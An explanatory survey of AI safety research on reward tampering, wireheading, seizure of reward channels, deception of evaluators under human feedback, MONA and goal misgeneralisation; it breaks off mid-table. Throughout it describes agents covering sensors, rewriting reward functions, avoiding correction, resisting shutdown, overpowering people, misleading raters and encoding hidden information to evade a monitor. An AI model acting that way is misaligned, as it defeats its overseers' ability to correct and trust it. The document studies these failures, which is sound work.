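*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *reward function tampering* for a cleaning robot rewriting its reward function, and *input tampering* for the robot covering its lens. A robot that maximises received reward will rewrite the function. A robot that uses its current function to score predicted readings gains nothing by rewriting the function, but still gains by covering the lens. Only a robot that scores predicted states prefers to clean, because corrupting its readings doesn't raise its score.

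### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau describe a general version of the covered lens. Their *delusion box* sits between the environment and the agent's input. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation before passing it on. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it.

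A reinforcement learner would program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not before. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

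A goal seeker receives a single reward when its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves that reward. Suppose it could meet the condition with three faked observations or ten steps of honest work. If faking succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth at least $p/8$, while honest work is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent will fake the observations if $p$ is above 1/128. A prediction seeker, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, would make the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Both agents stop receiving real observations of the world as a result, whereas the reinforcement learner can alter its reward and still receive other information.

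The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself, so it has no reason to use the box regularly. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments for most of these results are informal. But few designers want information above everything else. For example, a knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would have no reason to clean a floor it already understood.

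Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already receives full reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. In the simplified case they analyse, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

### Utility functions over histories and beliefs

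The goal seeker uses the delusion box even though its goal is fixed, because the goal refers only to observations. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described *observation-utility* agents, which apply a utility function to the whole history they predict, including their own actions. Such a function could score a clean picture at zero if the robot had covered the lens.

Everitt and colleagues note that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could install it directly. To be useful, the function would have to detect corrupted readings in general, including those produced by tricks the designer never considered.

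Dewey also described *value learners*, which assign probabilities to several utility functions. A value learner chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible future history and $U$ a possible utility function. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, uses the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose each is equally likely to be right, a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and phoning you first costs 0.1. The value learner scores the delivery with the probabilities it will have after the call, so phoning is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5. If it kept its present even odds when scoring the delivery, phoning would seem to be worth only 0.4, and it would guess.

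In *wireheading*, an agent takes control of its own reward. According to the post, value learning does not allow this in the traditional sense, even when the agent scores the future with its future beliefs, because the updates to the utility function are abstract, not physical. Overwriting the drone's memory would not change the rule $P(U \mid h)$ that it uses to evaluate plans. The designer still has to choose a good rule, or the drone may gain by steering what it learns.

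Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the utility function should apply to the agent's beliefs about the environment, such as the probability that the floor is clean. Sensor readings would then matter only as evidence. A robot that had covered its lens would not treat the picture as evidence that the floor was clean, and it would have a reason to keep the lens clear so that it could find the dirt.

Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned the first model into the second, the same reward function would start to reward a dirty floor.

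### Wrong objectives, wrong predictions and resistance to correction

An agent that scores predicted states may still have the wrong objective. If the robot's function counts only dirt, cleaning with a solvent that ruins the floor still scores 6. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

The agent may also make bad predictions. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that a two-minute wipe always works, so it expects a score of 8 from the wipe and prefers it to proper cleaning. If the wipe works only half the time and the robot never checks, the average score is 4. The reward signal from an uncovered camera would reveal the mistake, so a designer who stops the robot from maximising the signal should still let the robot learn from it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives a more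 drastic example, in which someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

An agent that judges the future by its present objective has a reason to keep that objective. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles.

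An agent that maximises received reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. If it instead maximises its current reward function and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user to protect the mistaken function and collects rocks. It has no incentive to make the function more generous.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds, but it would not make a detour to get the correction. It also won't protect a good function from accidental damage. It may contradict itself, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. A designer therefore has to decide whether protection from accidents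 or openness to correction matters more.

These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the function, the agent might have a reason to change it, to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### The argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning for the long term in an environment it has to learn about, would try to control the source of its reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

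Everything the agent has observed is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box (the *distal* model) or the number the camera records (the *proximal* model). The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent has a reason to control what the camera records instead of improving the world.

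The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including what produces its reward. Cohen imagines an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. It can do well only by using its early attempts to learn what earns points. Critics object that an agent might learn this without seeking reward for its own sake, and researchers disagree about whether trained systems seek reward at all.

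The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward to run a test when the information is worth it. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the proximal model, $G$ the extra reward it could collect if that model is true, and $c$ the reward it gives up to run the test. If the test always gives the right answer, running it is worthwhile when $pG > c$. Suppose $p$ is 0.001, $c$ is 1, and controlling the camera would add 0.1 to the reward at every step. For an agent that plans 100 steps ahead, $pG$ is 0.01, so it doesn't run the test. If it plans a million steps ahead, $pG$ is 100, so it runs the test.

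Cohen designed a pessimistic agent that does not meet this assumption. He thinks that agents trained to stay close to human behaviour might not meet it either, but expects that method to become much less useful once reinforcement learners generally outperform people.

The argument assumes that the proximal model doesn't start out vastly less probable than the distal one. Cohen accepts that this assumption fails for a program that has only ever played chess, since "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games. He expects the difference to be small for agents that already need a detailed model of the world, including cameras and computers. One of the podcast's hosts suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting reward is wrong. Cohen replies that if developers marked such cases with a button,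 the agent could hypothesise that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He is interested in whether many such corrections could make the proximal model too complicated to consider, but doesn't claim to know.

The agent must also be able to run a test with little sacrifice. An agent that plans only for the near future may not be able to, because a test would use up much of the time it plans for. An agent that has stopped learning could not use the result. Cohen expects many developers to want long-term planning and continued learning anyway, so these objections identify safer designs but don't show that developers will choose them.

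The next assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve something if no theoretical argument rules it out. Cohen's counterexample is again one of his own designs, which would physically isolate the AI and a human operator for the whole period over which the AI maximises reward. He thinks one could make a theoretical argument that the agent in this set-up cannot interfere with its reward.

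Finally, the agent must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen applies this only to systems far beyond human ability. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, leaving none for growing food.

A host asks why such an agent would take over the world when it could more easily alter its own code. Cohen answers that an agent whose goal is for the camera to record a high number gains nothing by changing its code. Even an agent whose goal concerned a number in its memory would still have to prevent people from shutting it down the next day. The host still thinks the agent might alter its code first, but Cohen's second answer holds in either order. It also matches Ring and Orseau's result that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts to preserve itself.

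How far the agent would go is less certain. Cohen says it would act to raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 - 10⁻⁶ to 1 - 10⁻⁷. If full reward is 1 unit a year and failure means losing all of it, this gains 0.9 units on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the gain is only about 0.00009 units, and a very small loss of reward would outweigh it. The most extreme version of the conclusion therefore requires an agent that hardly discounts the future and loses almost no reward by seeking extra security.

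Cohen puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more, using deliberately optimistic estimates. That figure is only as reliable as the estimates, which are his own judgements about laws, developers and the six assumptions.

He also rejects Everitt and colleagues' remedies. He thinks reward function tampering isn't a real problem for agents that plan with a model of the world, because an agent that already has its reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change. However, an agent that models the computer it runs on might represent the function anyway.

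His more serious objection is that their remedy for input tampering requires a known environment, which designers cannot provide for the real world. But Everitt and colleagues do allow for unknown environments, if observations sometimes reveal progress on the task and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. For an agent that learns its own model of the world, the remedy therefore depends on whether designers can write a reward function that identifies a clean floor, or a better world, in that model and still does so as the model changes.

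## Training on results, on forecasts and on human judgement

It is hard to write a reward function that detects a clean floor inside a learned model of the world, so most developers train on something easier to collect. They can score what happened, ask people how good the outcome looks, or ask someone to predict how well an action will turn out. All three are proxies, and they fail under different conditions.

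### Averaging realised returns

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the policy with the highest average return under the environment's true frequencies,

$$J(\pi) = E_{\text{true}}[\,G \mid \pi\,],$$

where $G$ is the return of one episode, such as one cleaning job. The learner cannot observe $J$. It observes the returns of single episodes, whose average approaches $J(\pi)$ as their number grows. In *policy-gradient* methods, for example, the learner makes the actions in an episode more likely if the return was above a baseline and less likely if it was below. A lucky episode strengthens a bad action, but over many episodes the unlucky ones weaken it by more.

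Suppose the cleaning robot receives the intended value of each job as its reward. Solvent then returns 10 on the 60 per cent of floors that are sealed and -20 on the rest, while water always returns 7. After one job with each, solvent looks better 60 per cent of the time. After five jobs with solvent, its average is above 7 only if all five floors were sealed, which happens 8 per cent of the time. After nine jobs, the chance that its average is above 7 falls to 1 per cent. Rare losses take longer to show up, and one that occurs once in a thousand jobs will not occur in the first hundred about 90 per cent of the time.

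This average does not depend on anyone's prior beliefs. The robot's mistaken belief that 95 per cent of floors are sealed would do no lasting harm if the robot tried both cleaners often enough and the training floors resembled the later ones. Averaging removes the effect of luck and corrects beliefs about the actions the learner tries, but it does not correct proxy error. For example, if the reward is dirt removed, more jobs only make the robot more certain that solvent scores 8.

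### Imitating the episodes that went well

Some methods use realised returns without averaging them. A *return-conditioned* policy learns by imitation, using a model trained on a log of past episodes to predict the action taken from the situation and the return that followed. When the policy is used, the model is given the current situation and a high return as input, and the system takes the action it predicts. The Decision Transformer, published in 2021, popularised this approach, which lets developers treat reinforcement learning as an ordinary prediction problem.

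Suppose a gamble returns 10 or -15 with equal probability, and a safe action always returns 1. A log of 1,000 episodes contains 500 gambles and 500 safe actions. About 250 episodes returned 10, all of them gambles. A model asked for a return of 10 will therefore gamble every time, for an average return of 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 15 = -2.5. If the developer asks for 1 instead, the model will choose the safe action and get 1. A log of a million episodes would not help, because every return of 10 would still come from a gamble. A learner that averaged the returns of each action would choose the safe one.

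Selecting episodes by their return also selects them by how the coin landed. The gamble wins half the time overall, but it wins every time among the episodes that returned 10. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove a general version of this in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Given unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy that remembers the whole episode reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal does not change the probabilities of what the environment did in it. A game with no chance in it meets this condition. Many popular benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

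Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the logged episodes into clusters before any imitation. One network assigns the clusters, and a second predicts the environment's next state using the cluster labels. The first network's training penalises labels that help the second, so the labels carry little information about luck. It also rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the network could put every episode in one cluster. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average for its cluster and trains the policy on these averages. In the example, the gambles would form a cluster with an average return of -2.5 and the safe acts a cluster with an average of 1, so a developer who asked for the best available return would get the safe act.

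Paster and colleagues ran tests on three tasks. The first offers two losing gambles and a guaranteed reward of 1. In the second, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The third is a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The highest possible average score in each task is 1. CQL, the comparison method, estimates expected values from logged data.

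| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | -0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. The paper's table gives 0.80, but its text puts the average at no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The other results agree with the theory. In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5 per cent of the log to all 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. CQL also solved the gambling task without clustering, so a developer can avoid the problem by estimating expected returns.

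It is therefore safe to average realised results, but not to select by them. The same caution applies to other methods, such as training a model on the decisions of a company's most profitable traders.

### Scores based on what an evaluator believes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward may not depend on the result at all. A person who compares two answers, or two logs of an agent's work, scores what they think happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of each episode. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $o(s)$ what the evaluator saw of it. The evaluator forms beliefs about the rest and judges the episode by its expected return under those beliefs:

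$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = E_{\text{evaluator}}[\,G \mid o(s)\,].$$

A reward model fitted to enough of these judgements learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = E_{\text{true}}[\,G_{\text{obs}} \mid \pi\,]$, which averages the evaluator's beliefs over what really happens. The evaluator is assumed to always want the right thing and to make no systematic errors apart from those beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic, so the failures their model predicts are a minimum.

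They define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best policy:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy's episodes by more on average, and the policy looks better as a result.
- In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates its episodes by less on average, but the policy is really worse.

Neither definition mentions intent. Overjustification is like a PhD student spending a whole meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next step.

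If training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, at least one of these failures must occur (provided that what the evaluator sees depends on what happened without any randomness). The proof is short. Write $\bar E^+$ for a policy's average overestimate and $\bar E^-$ for its average underestimate, so that

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the trained policy. Either its $\bar E^+$ must then be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $\bar E^-$ must be lower, which is overjustification.

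In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python for a user and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, and success is worth 5 and failure -1. By default the log records only failures, so a log that shows no failure means that the agent either succeeded or never tried. The agent can also produce a long log that proves its success, but this annoys the user, which carries a penalty of 1. The table compares a trusting evaluator, who reads a log with no failure as success with probability 0.9, with a suspicious one, who uses 0.1.

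| Choice | True average | As a trusting evaluator sees it | As a suspicious evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | -0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains the agent to do nothing, because it takes silence as a sign of success, while trying risks a visible failure. The suspicious evaluator trains the agent to produce the long log. Neither evaluator gives the highest reward to the best choice, the default log. Telling evaluators to be sceptical isn't a complete remedy, because it makes the agent less likely to do nothing but more likely to produce the long log.

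Under partial observation, a policy can also influence which chance outcomes the evaluator sees. In another of the examples, the trained policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck, even though it controls neither. The evaluator therefore sees a biased sample of outcomes, and averaging more judgements would not remove the bias. If the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would disappear, because the evaluator could correctly interpret when the agent did not reveal an outcome. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

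A developer who knows what evaluators believe can correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. It failed in the fourth, which involved a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation looked the same to the evaluator with or without the command, so no set of judgements could reveal how much the evaluator minded its use. Lang and colleagues also attribute one of the three successes to luck. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* objects that the approach requires either measurable beliefs or a known right answer for the task, which limits its use in open-ended work.

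The 2026 paper adds that the problem is growing because inspecting an agent's work takes more resources as its tasks become more complex.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Evaluators who see a whole conversation can still misjudge it if its value depends on what happens next. A customer may rate a shopping assistant highly at the end of a conversation and find out a week later that the television lacks the feature they wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this rating *foresight* feedback because it depends on the customer's forecast. What the assistant says can make that forecast more optimistic, so training on the rating rewards the assistant for giving customers false hopes.

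Their alternative is to collect the feedback in *hindsight*. In both cases the score is an expected utility $U$, but the probabilities come from different places:

$$\text{foresight: } E_{\text{customer}}[\,U \mid \text{conversation}\,] \qquad\quad \text{hindsight: } E_{\text{simulator}}[\,U\,].$$

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates what the customer does and what happens as a result. The evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the simulation. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but it estimates the outcome without access to the assistant's claims, so exaggerating does not improve the assistant's rating.

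The main experiment used a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues scored utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored -1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,850 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,500 scored 0.81.

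They trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant in two ways. Satisfaction is on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on preferences, immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| Direct training on preferences, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. In one conversation, this assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none of them had it. Reinforcement learning with hindsight still gave a utility of 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate.

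Two hundred people then shopped with 8-billion-parameter assistants trained in the same two ways. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before | Rating after | Utility | Share who regretted their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | -0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

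The assistants' ratings before the outcome hardly differ, so a company that measured only those would have no reason to prefer the better one. In a related result, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that Llama-3-8b made deceptive positive claims more often after ordinary human-feedback training, both in scenarios where the truth was unknown (20.9 per cent before training) and in those where it was negative (11.8 per cent).

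These effects are large, but the shop setting suits the method because the relevant consequence is a single fact about a product, which is revealed at once and can't be changed by anything the assistant says. When consequences take longer, the evaluator has to see further ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two options by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the maximum total discounted reward is 100, and the bound is 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. A short simulation of a slow process therefore guarantees little. The training feedback also came from a language model, and people took part only in testing the result.

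### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite. They worry about agents that earn a high score through a multi-step plan in which an early step corrupts the evaluation of a later one. Overseers can patch the reward only after they notice the bad behaviour, which they may be unable to do if the agent is more capable than they are.

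Their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, changes what each action can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner credits an action with all the reward that follows it. In MONA, it credits the action only with

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. A step that merely prepares a trick earns nothing extra, even if the trick would succeed and nobody would detect it.

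In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and received reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the task. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored well on these and badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model received less reward but did better on the separate tests. The reward was calculated the same way in both versions, and the only difference was whether the reward for the code was also used to train the model's test-writing.

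In the second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and it almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

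The third environment was a grid where an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. The second block adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so obstructing the camera increases the total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

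The approval has to be a real forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the result of passing the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The model went back to encoding nationality in its tone, because the copy also responded to tone. They regard this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. The failure suggests that simulated consequences are risky when the agent can influence whoever or whatever acts next in the simulation. It doesn't undermine the shopping results, because the assistant there had no way to plant information that would improve a later score.

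MONA has two main drawbacks. An agent trained with it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to understand. The usual example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from gaining through tricks that need only one step, such as telling an overseer what they want to hear, which is the failure that hindsight feedback reduced.

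### Choosing between the three

The cleaning robot illustrates how the choice depends on the circumstances. Suppose the damage from solvent takes a few days to show, and the building's manager thinks 80 per cent of floors are sealed. The table gives the average reward for each cleaner.

| Source of reward | Solvent | Water | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of dirt removed | 8 | 7 | solvent |
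| Manager's rating on the day | 4 | 7 | water |
| The same, after the robot has raised the manager's estimate to 95 per cent | 8.5 | 7 | solvent |
| Inspection a week later | -2 | 7 | water |
| The same, after the robot has waxed over the damage | 10 | 7 | solvent |
| Manager's approval in advance | 4 | 7 | water |

Training on results is the best of the three methods when nobody can tamper with the measurement, because it scores the intended value of what actually happened. It needs enough trials to average out luck, and somebody has to bear the losses from failures. It suits games and exact calculations, where results arrive quickly and the scoring rule captures what the designer wants. Even there, rewarding right answers also rewards lucky guesses.

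Human ratings are more useful when nobody can write down everything that matters. If the agent can influence what people expect, as the shopping assistant could, it is better to collect ratings after the consequences have occurred. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-off ratings may be incomplete or misleading when consequences are delayed, and that developers need ways to track how users' judgements change. A reward model trained on later ratings will still score some behaviour too highly, and strong selection can favour that behaviour.

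Approval in advance is attractive when the agent can tamper with the later evidence. The manager would see no reason to wax a floor that was already clean, so waxing it would get no reward. But this method depends on the accuracy of the manager's forecast. A manager who wrongly put the chance of a seal at 95 per cent would approve solvent, and would never discover the error because the method excludes results. Excluding results can also waste the robot's skill. If the robot learned to recognise sealed floors by the sound of its wheels, an accurate inspection would give it an average reward of 8.8 per floor. A manager who didn't understand how it did this would approve only water, for a reward of 7.

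In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They suggested it for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable and the monitor may miss some failures. They ranked ways of producing the approval from safest to least safe, starting with an overseer's own forecast, then simulated outcomes, then real ones. They left to future work which of these best balances safety and performance in realistic settings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies learned approval in the grid task and warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

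Feedback based on results can vary in how much it interprets them. *HINT-SD* (2026) trains agents on long tasks by having a model review a failed attempt, identify the step that caused the failure and write advice for that step. This worked better than using the environment's raw output as feedback. The experiment measured task success, not whether the agents gamed their scores, so it supports hindsight as a way to teach skills but does not show whether it is safe against an agent that can influence what the reviewer sees.

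## What a trained system pursues outside its training conditions

Training uses feedback only to adjust a policy. Once developers deploy the policy with frozen parameters, it may never receive another reward, and it may encounter situations that training did not include. Its behaviour then depends on the goals it acquired in training, and many goals can lead to the same training reward.

### Reward as a selection pressure

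The argument that an advanced agent would seize its reward channel starts from an agent that maximises reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that reinforcement learning will produce one. He calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods and runs roughly as follows:

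1. Reward affects a policy by making certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. While a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin, the decisions that earn reward are mostly about rubbish and bins, not about reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens decisions about rubbish and bins.
4. A robot that aims to clear rubbish, and predicts that pressing its own reward button would replace this aim, has a reason not to press it.
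5. So reward will probably not be the trained robot's main goal.

The fact that training selects for high reward does not show that a trained system will pursue reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally aim at it. This argument does not establish which goal a system will acquire.

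*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics. A system learns its target states from feedback and acts to bring them about. In reinforcement learning, reward is a success metric by design. Researchers have to find out for each system whether reward also becomes a target state.

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argues that training will often produce a system that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded. If the system understands the world well, this policy can earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. This requires training situations in which the two policies earn different amounts. Lukas Finnveden thinks such situations are common, because a system trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. Steve Byrnes replies that a slight advantage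 may not be decisive, because training often includes regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, which can favour a policy that earns a little less.

The second premise is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen decisions that already take reward into account. Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed this case.

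A policy can also learn to respond to reward if it receives its past rewards as an input. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and which lever gives reward changes occasionally. Training favours a network that switches levers after a few failures, and the network keeps doing this after its parameters are frozen. A network without that input would keep pulling the same lever.

### The coin at the end of the level

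A trained system's *behavioural objective* is the reward function it appears to optimise, which an observer can try to infer from its behaviour. This can differ from the reward used in training even when that reward matches the designer's intention exactly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

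One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved it to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

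Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In a later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Training scores could not have revealed the problem. Because the coin was always at the end of the level, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end would get the same score in every episode. More CoinRun levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. By contrast, more jobs exposed the cleaning robot's losses from using solvent, because some of its training floors were unsealed.

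Something other than the score must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent reward. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had provided no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice could be wrong only in relation to what the designer intended but had not stated.

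The behavioural objective is itself uncertain, since the CoinRun agent might have been seeking the tall wall instead of moving right. Further tests favoured moving right. To separate wrong goals from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system takes in the test:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

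The definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the path a system takes. The first is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second is its probability if the system is a *device* $d$, a policy that optimises nothing. The weights $\eta$ in these probabilities are priors that the researcher chooses. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the test reward is low and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

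Varied training helps because it makes the two goals earn different scores. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test. But these experimenters already knew that they had to vary the coin's position.

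### Average return and largest regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a system when only a few training levels separate the goals. Standard training maximises the average return over all the levels. The alternative minimises the largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the system's return and that of the best policy for that level.

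In an invented example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training levels and somewhere else in the other. One policy always goes to the corner. Another finds the cheese wherever it is but takes slightly longer, so it scores 0.99 out of a possible 1. After deployment, the cheese is away from the corner 90 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Largest regret | Average after deployment |
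|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 |
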